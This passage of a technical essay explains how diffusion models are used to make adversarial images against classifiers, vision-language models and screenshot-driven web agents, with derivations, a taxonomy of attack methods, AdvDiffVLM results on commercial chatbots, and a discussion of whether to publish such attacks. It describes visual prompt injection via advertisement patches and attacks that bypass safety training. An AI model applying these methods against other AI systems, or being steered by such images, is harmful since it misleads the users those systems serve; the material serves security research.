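# Image generators as a means of attacking deployed AI systems, and the case for and against publishing such attacks

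## Adversarial images, diffusion models and the dual-use question

Diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators, can also produce natural-looking pictures that cause another AI system to give a wrong answer or act against its user. Security researchers make such pictures to find weaknesses, and they publish papers that explain how they did it. Attackers can read these papers too. Whether researchers should keep publishing them, and in how much detail, depends largely on technical facts.

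### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input made to cause an AI model to give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who studied image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Given a picture $x$ that the classifier $f$ labelled correctly, and some other label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce the other label:

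$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l$$

Here $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. For every picture and every network tested, an approximate search found a change too small to notice easily. One set of images pairs photographs of unrelated things with altered copies that look the same to a person. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every copy "ostrich".

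The classic example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda changed the label given by the classifier GoogLeNet from "panda" to "gibbon". The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reproduces the image with both labels.

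Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because their effects add up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts each of $n$ values by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, choosing the directions so that every shift pushes the total the same way, changes the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, so shifts too small to see can change the total a lot. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because it mostly cancels itself out. Real networks are not this simple, but Goodfellow and colleagues claim that they are close enough to linear for the argument to hold. Their main evidence is that the attack they derived from it, which needs little computation, works on many networks.

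For years, researchers measured the stealth of an attack by how much it changed the pixel values. This measure is easy to compute, and no human has to check the altered image. A tiny change cannot turn a panda into a different animal, so if the classifier's label changes, the classifier must be wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers on defences that used this measure.

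Gilmer and colleagues also thought that limiting the numerical size of a change was a bad rule for security work. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel produces a large numerical difference that is almost invisible, so the number is a poor measure of what people notice. Their more serious objection was that they had looked for a real product whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and had not found a convincing one. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants the picture to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with odd cropping.

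Dropping the limit on size gives the unrestricted adversarial example, which may differ from any original by any amount, provided it still looks natural. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define it formally. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier gives. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

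$$\{\,x \in \mathcal{O} \;:\; o(x) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

The definition doesn't refer to an original image, so people have to judge what each picture shows. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, to draw handwritten digits that a classifier would mislabel. They showed each picture to five paid raters and took the majority vote. The classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, on the data it covered, small pixel changes could succeed no more than 5.8% of the time. The raters recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of the pictures that the classifier got wrong. As Song and colleagues say, this doesn't contradict the guarantee, which doesn't cover pictures drawn from scratch, but an attacker has no reason to avoid such pictures.

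### What an attacker knows, and what counts as success

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they assume the attacker has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the standard terms. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its structure and parameters, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see the internals and can at most submit inputs and look at the answers, as any customer of a hosted service does. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

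A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong output, say "gibbon". An untargeted attack aims at any wrong output and is therefore easier.

An attacker without white-box access to a model can sometimes attack it by making an adversarial example on a substitute model whose internals they can see, then submitting it to the target. Transfer is the success of an adversarial example made on one model against another. Szegedy and colleagues observed modest transfer as early as 2013. Adversarial images of digits that fooled one small network every time also caused errors in 6.6% of cases on a larger network of similar design, while random noise stronger than the adversarial change caused no errors on the larger network. Vassilev and colleagues report a common explanation, that different models trained for the same task learn boundaries between categories that partly coincide.

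Most papers summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the study defines it. Song and colleagues counted a success only where human raters still saw the right digit, and a study that skips this check can report a higher rate for the same images. A 90% rate is also much harder to reach with targeted black-box attacks than with untargeted white-box attacks.

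### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a generative model that makes an image by removing noise step by step. Its design has two halves, one that ruins pictures and one that restores them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce images of high quality, and they write each step of the ruining half, the forward process, as

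$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

The symbol $x_{t-1}$ stands for the picture after $t-1$ steps. To produce the next version, $x_t$, the process shrinks every pixel value slightly, by the factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$, then adds random noise from a bell curve with variance $\beta_t$, independently for each value ($I$ expresses the independence). The small numbers $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ form a fixed schedule. This half involves no learning, as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) points out.

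The steps also combine into one. Write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to step $t$, and the noisy picture at any step follows directly from the original $x_0$ and a single draw of noise $\epsilon$ (a different quantity from the attacker's small shift above):

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Ho and colleagues used a thousand steps, with $\beta_t$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. This gives the original picture a weight of about 0.28 at the halfway point and about 0.006 at the end, when the result is practically pure noise.

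Only the restoring half is learned. During training, Ho and colleagues take a real picture, pick a step at random, add the corresponding noise and have a neural network estimate the noise from the result. They then adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its estimate. To generate a new picture, they start from pure noise, use the network's estimate to remove a little of it, add a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeat for each remaining step. The resulting picture resembles the training images but is not one of them.

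Diffusion models are useful to an attacker for two reasons. First, they learn from natural pictures, so their output tends to look natural even when it matches no existing image, as an unrestricted adversarial example requires. Second, they form the picture gradually, so an attacker can intervene along the way. Guidance does this by adding an extra term at each denoising step to steer the image towards a chosen property, such as looking like a dog or being misclassified by a certain classifier.

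### Models that answer questions about images, and agents that act on them

Unlike a classifier, which can only choose from its list of labels, a vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* uses the open model PaliGemma 2 as its example. One component of PaliGemma 2 converts the image into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. The system joins these to the tokens of the user's question and passes the whole sequence to the language model, which produces the answer.

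Whoever controls the picture controls part of the input to the language model. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the model is given a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed question, whether to stop or go. Using white-box access to the model, NVIDIA changed the answer from "stop" to "go" with a small change to the pixels. The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", a word that the designer of a driving system might never have planned for.

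An agent is a model that acts through a browser or computer, often using screenshots. The surrounding software sends the model a screenshot and the user's task, carries out the action the model returns, such as a click at a certain point, and then repeats the process. A screenshot of a web page can contain material from strangers. NVIDIA describes an attacker who controls only a banner advertisement and optimises only its pixels. Visual prompt injection is the general term for an image that makes a model follow an outsider's instruction or take an action the outsider chose.

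NVIDIA itself describes such patches as fragile. They depend on exact placement and, in the physical world, on lighting and camera noise. An advertisement on a screen at least isn't affected by lighting.

### Research models and deployed systems

In this dispute, a deployed system is one that people outside the laboratory can use: a model behind a commercial interface, a product built on such a model, or an agent working on live web pages. Many published attacks instead target a model that the researchers downloaded and could inspect in full.

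An attacker who can fool a model in a research setting still faces several obstacles when attacking a deployed product. The company that runs a commercial model usually keeps its internals secret, so the attacker has to rely on repeated queries or on attacks that transfer from other models. The product may also check the model's inputs and outputs, and NVIDIA stresses that the security of the whole system depends on those parts as much as on the model. If the target is an agent that makes purchases, getting it to misdescribe a picture does not necessarily make it buy the wrong thing.

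The size of the gap in practice keeps changing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogued fifty papers, most of them on attacks that use diffusion models, and concluded that those attacks had not yet closed the gap on the leading closed models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which presents an attack on the image-processing part of vision-language models, likewise found that plain transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones. But its method did better than earlier ones on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 when it used several substitute models at once and varied the input. The title of a September 2026 paper, *One Attack to Fool Them All*, claims "highly transferable" black-box attacks on frontier models. The title alone doesn't establish that result, but it is a reason not to treat the gap as permanent.

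### Dual use and the choices open to a researcher

A finding or tool is dual-use if it can serve both protection and harm. The attack behind the panda picture is an example. Goodfellow and colleagues also used it for defence, by adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to a network's training data. The network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because the attack and the defence used the same formula, it would have been hard to publish one without the other.

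A researcher who has found a working attack has roughly four options:

- Full publication puts the method, and often the code, in front of everyone at once.
- Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed time.
- Staged release makes the general finding public early and holds back the details or the code, either until later or for people whom the researcher has vetted.
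- Non-disclosure keeps the finding among those who made it.

People weigh these options differently partly because their values differ. But much of the disagreement turns on three questions of fact:

1. **Do the attacks work on deployed systems?** If they succeed only on models that the researcher can open up and inspect, a paper gives an attacker little to use today, though perhaps more later as transfer improves.
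2. **Do attackers need them?** Gilmer and colleagues compare the subtly altered stop sign, which takes expertise and may not transfer to a real car, with knocking the sign over. If cruder means do the job, publishing the refined ones adds little to the danger.
3. **Does publication lead to repair?** A company can often patch an ordinary software bug soon after hearing of it. Vassilev and colleagues still call it an open problem to build models that resist adversarial examples without losing accuracy, so a warning may reach people who have no complete remedy to apply.

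## How an image generator is steered to produce a misleading picture

Without steering, a diffusion model generates pictures that resemble its training data. To get a picture that also misleads a second model, an attacker has to use that second model to steer the generation. Researchers first developed the mathematics for this so that a diffusion model could draw a requested subject, such as a corgi, and the attacks reuse it with a different source for the steering signal.

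### The guided score

The probability density of natural pictures, $p(x)$, is high for pictures like those in the training data and very low for static. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. It has one component for each pixel value and points in the direction in which a small change most increases $p(x)$, making the picture more natural.

A diffusion model doesn't compute $p(x)$, but its noise estimate supplies the score. For a noisy picture $x_t$, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, write the relation as

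$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The minus sign is there because the noise points away from natural pictures.

Now suppose someone wants only pictures that meet a condition $c$, for instance that they show a corgi. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

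Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to $x$. The term $p(c)$ is the same for every picture, so its gradient is zero, and what remains is the guided score:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term keeps the picture natural. The second pulls it towards the condition $c$ and can come from a separate classifier that estimates $p(c \mid x)$. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) used this sum to generate pictures of a chosen class. The method works without retraining the diffusion model, which is a large part of its appeal, including to attackers.

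Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already shown what the extra term does at a single denoising step, and Dhariwal and Nichol review their derivation. Without guidance, the model draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Over such a short distance the classifier's log probability is close to a straight line, with some gradient $g$. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line gives another bell curve of the same width with a different centre, so guidance simply moves the mean:

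$$\mu \;\longrightarrow\; \mu + s\,\Sigma\, g$$

The number $s$ is the strength of the guidance. At $s=1$ the step follows Bayes' rule. Any other value amounts to replacing $p(c \mid x)$ with $p(c \mid x)^s$, so the target distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^s$.

In practice, a guidance strength of $s=1$ was too weak. Dhariwal and Nichol found that the classifier then gave the requested class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures didn't look like that class to a person. With stronger guidance, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures became convincing but less varied. Between strengths of 1 and 10, a standard measure of variety fell from 0.65 to 0.44, while a measure of realism rose from 0.56 to 0.76. The result at $s=1$ shows that a classifier's output can differ from a person's judgment even when nobody is attacking the classifier.

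In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) asked whether classifier-guided pictures score well on automatic quality measures only because they fool the classifiers those measures rely on. They raised the question because this kind of guidance follows a classifier's gradient, as many adversarial attacks do. Luo (2022), in the tutorial *Understanding Diffusion Models*, calls the second term of the guided score the "adversarial gradient".

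Ho and Salimans proposed an alternative that uses no classifier. They trained one network to estimate the noise both with and without a label, then exaggerated the difference between the two estimates. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two exact scores equals the gradient a classifier would have supplied (*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, 2025). The method reached a similar trade-off between quality and variety, which suggests that classifier guidance had not succeeded merely by fooling classifiers.

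### From guidance to attack

If plain guidance towards "gibbon" is strong enough, the generator produces a picture of a gibbon. A classifier that labels it "gibbon" is correct, so the attack has failed. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) call such failures flipped-label examples and point out that an attack success rate counts them as successes.

An attack therefore needs two labels, the true label $y$ that people should give the picture and the attack label $y_a$ that the victim (the model under attack) should give it. Dai, Liang and Xiao want pictures that are natural examples of $y$ and that the victim $f$ nonetheless labels $y_a$. The victim's output depends only on the picture, so the same use of Bayes' rule gives

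$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y,\, y_a) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) + \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$$

Here $p_f(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability that the victim model assigns to the attack label. The first term comes from a generator with classifier-free guidance, which keeps drawing, say, a mushroom. The second term comes from the victim model's gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access.

The attack looks for pictures of $y$ that lie on the wrong side of the victim's boundary, so it depends on how many such errors the victim makes on natural-looking pictures. If there are many, a picture can satisfy both terms of the formula at once, but if there are few, the terms conflict and strong guidance produces a picture that no longer looks like $y$.

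Ordinary classifier guidance also requires a classifier that works on noisy pictures, because that is what it receives for most of the process. Ho and Salimans note that an ordinary pretrained classifier generally won't do, and an attacker cannot retrain the victim to handle noise. Early in the process, the victim's gradient may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat the finished picture. Dai, Liang and Xiao add a second form of guidance that partly deals with this. They let the process finish, take the victim's gradient on the clean result, use it to adjust the starting noise, and run the process again. Other methods start with a real picture and add only a little noise, so the picture is never far from clean.

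The second term is missing for a closed commercial model. In *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make such models describe a picture with text the attacker chose. They used several versions of CLIP as stand-ins. CLIP is an open model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that matching items get similar lists. An ordinary image generator first makes a picture from the target text. The method then steers the attack picture so that its CLIP numbers become more like those of the target picture.

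Because of this substitution, Bayes' rule motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its result. The similarity between two lists of numbers is not the probability that a particular victim will give a particular answer. The printed derivation also has a minus sign in front of the guidance term, where the standard result has a plus. The minus arises because Guo and colleagues differentiate with respect to the noisier picture, which is already fixed at that point, instead of the cleaner one that the step is about to draw.

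Dai, Liang and Xiao say their method has theoretical support that earlier ones lacked. The claim is fair, but the support covers only an ideal case with an exact score, an exact guidance term and very small steps. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) distinguishes the exact guidance term from the gradient of a trained classifier, which only approximates it. *Conditional Flow Matching for Bayesian Posterior Inference* (2025) states directly that guidance doesn't aim at exact conditional sampling and that the quality of the approximation depends on the guidance strength.

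### Four roles for the diffusion model

"Diffusion-based attack" covers methods that have little in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed sort their catalogue by the role diffusion plays, and separate attacks that use gradients to steer the diffusion process from attacks that use the model only to render a picture. Some of their classes, such as attacks on diffusion models themselves, fall outside the subject here. Four roles matter for misleading pictures, and only guidance during denoising has been described so far.

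**Changing the latent code of an existing picture.** Some versions of denoising add no fresh noise, so each step is predictable and can be run backwards, at least approximately. Running the steps backwards turns a real photograph into a code from which the model can rebuild it. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* describes editing pictures by changing such codes. An attacker also edits the code, but chooses the edit for its effect on the system under attack. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, did this with computer-generated faces, looking for a small change to the code that would make deepfake detectors label the decoded face as real. They changed the code only near the end of denoising, when the content of the picture has largely settled.

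This method must backpropagate the gradient from the classifier's output through the remaining denoising steps to the code. Pei and colleagues computed it from several white-box classifiers at once, hoping that a change that fooled all of them would also fool others. The procedure does not sample from a conditional distribution. If the picture looks natural, it is because the decoder tends to produce natural pictures and the code has stayed close to that of a real one.

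**Confinement to a patch or page region.** An attacker often controls only part of what the victim receives, such as a sticker in a street scene or an advertisement on a web page. Let $M$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the attacker's region and 0 elsewhere. The victim then receives

$$\hat{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

where $x$ is the original scene, $p$ is the attacker's patch and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker can change only $p$, but the gradient comes from the victim's response to the whole of $\hat{x}$. Confinement is really a restriction on the other methods, and it combines with either guidance or latent codes. Alotaibi and Ahmed list printed patches and T-shirt designs made this way against object detectors, systems that find and label the things in a scene.

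In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) attack web agents by placing a generated patch in an advertiser's slot, assuming white-box access to the model behind the agent. Optimising only for the victim's response often got stuck, so they added a term that pushes the patch away from what the diffusion model would normally draw. This makes the attack stronger but loses some of the naturalness that $p(x)$ provides.

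In plain rendering, the attacker or another AI system decides what the picture should contain, and the diffusion model draws it. In IDEATOR, one of the methods Alotaibi and Ahmed describe, a vision-language model proposes ways to bypass another model's safety training, and an image generator turns them into pictures. HADES, a second example, combines lettering, a generated scene and an adversarial pattern laid over the top. It uses gradients only to compute the pattern, and none of them pass through the generator.

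| Role | What the attacker changes | Gradients | Access assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance during denoising | Each denoising step | Yes, from the victim or a stand-in | White-box access to the victim (Dai, Liang and Xiao) or to stand-ins (Guo and colleagues) |
| Latent code | The code of an existing picture | Yes, back through the denoising steps | White-box access to one or more classifiers (Pei and colleagues) |
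| Patch or page region | Only the pixels in the region | Usually, from the response to the whole scene | Control of the region, plus white-box access to the victim (Dai, Ma and colleagues) or a stand-in |
| Plain rendering | The description of the picture | None through the generator | Often black-box queries to the victim |

Published attacks on classifiers rely heavily on the first three rows. Alotaibi and Ahmed list eighteen attacks on image classifiers, face-recognition models and object detectors, none of them purely black-box. Nine assume white-box access, eight assume a substitute model or access to one component, and one covers both white-box and black-box settings.

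By contrast, of the ten attacks on vision-language models in the catalogue, Alotaibi and Ahmed count only two that steer or differentiate through the diffusion process, one of which is the CLIP-based method of Guo and colleagues. This matters for publication because a paper on guidance gives readers a technique they might not otherwise have, though they need access to a suitable model to use it. What readers get from a paper on plain rendering is mostly an idea for a picture, which anyone with an ordinary image generator can use.

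### A one-dimensional illustration

A toy example, which is the author's own and not taken from any paper, shows how effect trades against stealth. Let a single number $x$ stand for a picture. Natural pictures follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the victim errs whenever $x$ is greater than 1. Suppose also that $\log p(c \mid x)$ rises by one for every unit of $x$. No real log probability can rise for ever, so the straight line is only a local approximation. Guidance of strength $s$ then gives

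$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^s \;\propto\; e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{sx} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-s)^2/2}$$

which is the bell curve $\mathcal{N}(s,1)$. Guidance has moved the whole distribution to the right by $s$.

| Strength $s$ | Pictures that mislead the victim | Natural density at the new mean, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 1 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 0.011 |

The first unit of guidance strength raises the attacker's success rate by 34 percentage points, and a typical result is still 0.61 times as likely as the most ordinary picture. The third unit adds fewer than 14 points and makes a typical result about twelve times less likely than it was at two units. Reporting only success rates will tend to make strong guidance look better, because it leaves out this drop in likelihood.

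Hardening the victim makes this trade-off worse for the attacker. If better training means that the victim errs only when $x$ exceeds 2, guidance of strength 3 succeeds 84.1% of the time instead of 97.7%. To get back to 97.7%, the attacker needs a strength of 4, at which the relative density is about 0.0003. The attack can still succeed as often as before, but only with much less natural pictures.

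Guidance isn't always worth the trouble, either. In the original example, almost one natural picture in six already misleads the victim, so an attacker could generate pictures without guidance and try each one until one works, which would take about six tries on average. This requires no gradients, only the chance to submit pictures and see the answers. The pictures kept this way follow the exact conditional distribution, with a mean of about 1.5 and a relative density there of 0.31. Guidance at strength 3 overshoots because it also pushes pictures that would have worked anyway. If the victim erred only beyond 4, however, the attacker would need more than 30,000 tries on average, and a gradient would be valuable.

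In practice, guidance narrows a distribution as well as shifting it. In a toy example with three overlapping groups of points, Ho and Salimans show that strong guidance moves each group away from the others and squeezes most of its points into a small area. Dhariwal and Nichol measured the same loss of variety in generated pictures.

### What the derivation leaves open

The density column in the table does not measure what people notice, because $p(x)$ contains no information about what human vision is sensitive to. A colour photograph of the size mentioned earlier has about 150,000 values. If each independently followed $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the sum of their squares would average 150,000 and typically vary by about 550 from one picture to the next. A shift of 3 along a single direction adds only 9 to that sum. A picture can therefore be very unusual in the one respect to which the victim is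 sensitive and ordinary in every other. Whether a person notices depends on whether human vision is sensitive to the same thing.

Testing these attacks requires human judgement, but *How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few papers on unrestricted attacks included a human evaluation, and that none of these evaluations gave statistically significant results. Its successor, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), is the most careful test so far. It defines success more strictly than a mismatch between human and machine labels. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, the model must mislabel it, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a set tolerance of their rating for real pictures. The researchers screened participants for colour-blindness and checked that they understood the task. In tests with 346 people, three attacks that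 use diffusion and three that change colours all failed to make their changes imperceptible.

An earlier survey seems to point the other way, but the two results are compatible. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) reports that 87 people found its diffusion-based pictures stealthier than those of a standard attack on pixel values. A picture can look better than one covered in visible noise and still look worse than an untouched photograph. The larger study is the better guide to whether people fail to notice, but its standard may be stricter than some attackers need. Advertisers retouch their pictures all the time, so looking edited does not make an advertisement suspicious.

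The other gap is transfer from the stand-in to the victim. When the second term of the guided score comes from a stand-in, the mathematics describes pictures that mislead the stand-in, which may not mislead the victim. In a many-dimensional version of the toy example, the direction in which the victim is vulnerable makes an angle $\theta$ with the direction that the stand-in supplies. Only the portion $s\cos\theta$ of the shift then works against the victim. With $s=3$, the success rate is 97.7% when the two directions match, 69% when $\cos\theta=0.5$, and 24% when $\cos\theta=0.1$. Without any guidance it is 15.9%. The picture has moved just as far from natural pictures in all three guided cases, so an attacker with a poor stand-in loses just as much stealth for little gain in success.

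Guo and colleagues found a drop of this kind, from 100% success on an open model that shares a component with one of the stand-ins to between 17% and 58% on four commercial systems of the time. Bayes' rule doesn't give a value for $\theta$. When the victim is closed, attackers and researchers can't calculate it, so they have to submit pictures and count how many work.

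## Laboratory experiments on classifiers and vision-language models

Researchers first measured attack success on image classifiers, which are easy to download, and easy to score because a label is either right or wrong. Vision-language models are harder to attack and score. Few experiments with diffusion-generated images have tested commercial products, and the main one that steered the denoising process itself dates from 2024.

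### The early attacks on classifiers

Alotaibi and Ahmed describe DiffAttack (2024) as the first paper to make adversarial examples with a diffusion model. DiffAttack changes the latent code of a real photograph and uses an extra term to preserve the picture's layout. The attack needs white-box access to one classifier, but many of the resulting pictures also fooled classifiers with quite different designs. Dai, Liang and Xiao's AdvDiff used guidance instead. They tested it with white-box access on handwritten digits and on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures.

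A third method, AdvDiffuser (2023), had a success rate close to 100% even against some of the best-defended classifiers on a public ranking. White-box attacks on classifiers often reach such rates, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for an attacker who can't see inside the target.

Guo and colleagues later adapted AdvDiffuser to attack vision-language models it had no access to, and its success rate fell to between 8% and 27%. They suggest two reasons. First, an attack on a classifier has to displace only one correct label, while a vision-language model can describe the same picture in many ways and may choose another true description. Second, AdvDiffuser adds a fine pattern to the half-finished picture, and the remaining denoising steps remove much of that pattern. Both explanations are plausible, but the test was not neutral, because Guo and colleagues were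 adapting a competing method to a task it was not designed for.

### AdvDiffVLM

AdvDiffVLM, Guo and colleagues' CLIP-guided attack described earlier, alters a photograph so that the victim model's description matches a chosen target sentence. In one example, GPT-4V describes a photograph of a bird on a branch as a skateboarder performing a trick on a ramp.

For the main tests, Guo and colleagues used photographs from a 2017 research competition on adversarial examples and 1,000 sentences from a public set of captioned pictures. Their stand-ins were four versions of CLIP, two from each of two designs, weighted so that no single version dominated the guidance. A mask spread the changes over the picture but mostly spared the areas most important for recognising it.

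They tried the pictures on five open models. One of these, UniDiffuser, contains one of the four CLIP versions, so that test was grey-box. The tests on the other four models were black-box. An attack counted as a success if the model's description of the picture included the main object of the target sentence.

Guo and colleagues compared AdvDiffVLM with eleven other attacks. Two were versions of AdvDiffuser. The other nine changed the photograph's pixel values directly, by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Three of these only combined the stand-ins, while the other six also transformed the picture during the search so that the result depended less on the quirks of any one stand-in. The table compares AdvDiffVLM with the most successful of the three, CWA, and the most successful of the six, SIA-CWA.

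| Victim | CWA | SIA-CWA | AdvDiffVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser (grey-box) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA | 7.1% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 5.2% | 51.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3.8% | 47.8% | 58.6% |
| Img2LLM | 5.4% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| ERNIE Bot | not tested | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-4V | not tested | 35% | 37% |
| Copilot | not tested | 25% | 26% |
| Gemini | not tested | 12% | 17% |

AdvDiffVLM has the highest figure in every black-box row, but the largest increase in the table is between the two pixel attacks. On BLIP-2, transforming the picture during the search raised the success rate from 5% to 52% without guidance from a diffusion model. AdvDiffVLM's rate was 15 points higher than that. (The paper's text gives 10.9 points, which doesn't match its table.) On LLaVA, its lead is 1.7 points, less than the standard deviation Guo and colleagues report for either method over three repetitions.

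The choice of stand-ins probably helps explain LLaVA's high rate. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the visual part of LLaVA as a larger version of CLIP. A stand-in from the same family gives the attacker a good estimate of the direction in which the target model is vulnerable, even though the test is nominally black-box.

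The number of stand-ins mattered too. When Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with only one stand-in, a version of CLIP, AdvDiffVLM did slightly worse than a simpler version of SIA on three of four open models and about equally well on the fourth. They explain that guidance from one stand-in is too far from the true guidance term. So the advantage over pixel attacks may not carry over to an attacker who has only one stand-in.

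#### Speed

AdvDiffVLM took 139 seconds to make one picture on a single data-centre graphics processor. Guo and colleagues claim that it is 5 to 10 times faster than the leading attacks. Their timings give a slightly lower range, from 4.1 times as fast as AdvDiffuser to 8.8 times as fast as the slowest pixel attack. The three simplest pixel attacks were faster than AdvDiffVLM (69 to 125 seconds), but their success rate never exceeded 7.1% on any black-box model.

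The speed-up helps someone testing a model more than someone attacking it. Making 1,000 test pictures would take about 39 hours with AdvDiffVLM and 203 hours with SIA-CWA. An attacker who needs a single picture saves about ten minutes. But an attacker who makes many pictures and keeps only the ones that work saves as much time as the tester.

#### Commercial systems

Guo and colleagues tested the commercial systems with 100 photographs and 100 target sentences. They give no version numbers or test dates, so the age of the systems has to be estimated from their release dates. Baidu introduced ERNIE Bot in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4V in September 2023, Microsoft adopted the name Copilot for its chatbot in November 2023, and Google announced Gemini in December 2023. The results describe the products as they were in about 2024, and newer models have since replaced them.

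Within that limit, the results are good evidence that the attack worked on deployed systems. All four companies kept their models' internals secret, and Guo and colleagues carried out the attack without access to them. No unaltered photograph produced the target description, so the 37% success rate on GPT-4V can't be an accident of scoring. With 100 photographs, the margin of error is a little under 10 percentage points either way. Pictures made with English target sentences also worked on ERNIE Bot in Chinese, which suggests that the attack changed how the system interpreted the picture before it generated any text.

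The evidence that diffusion improved the attack is much weaker. AdvDiffVLM beat SIA-CWA by 2 percentage points on GPT-4V, 5 on Gemini, 1 on Copilot and 8 on ERNIE Bot. If the samples are independent, two rates in this range, each measured on 100 pictures, typically differ by 5 to 7 points by chance alone. Pooled across the four systems, the rates are 34.5% and 30.5%, a difference that chance could also explain. A picture-by-picture comparison might detect a smaller difference, but the paper gives only totals.

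In 2024, a reader who already knew the best pixel attack would have gained little extra success against commercial products from the publication of AdvDiffVLM, but would have gained speed and, if the claim about image quality holds, a less conspicuous picture.

### Similarity scores and success rates

Some of the comparisons in the AdvDiffVLM paper, including the one with a single stand-in, use a similarity score instead of a success rate. CLIP turns the victim's answer and the target sentence into lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar the two lists are. Any two descriptions of everyday scenes have something in common, so even an unaltered photograph scores 0.49 on BLIP-2. The CWA attack raises the score to 0.52 and succeeds 5% of the time, while AdvDiffVLM raises it to 0.64 and succeeds 67% of the time.

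Cao and colleagues report both kinds of measure for the same pictures, so one can be checked against the other. Their attack, IPGA, makes small changes to pixel values and uses no diffusion guidance. They ran it and five other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was a complete success, a partial success or a failure. Only complete successes counted towards the success rate.

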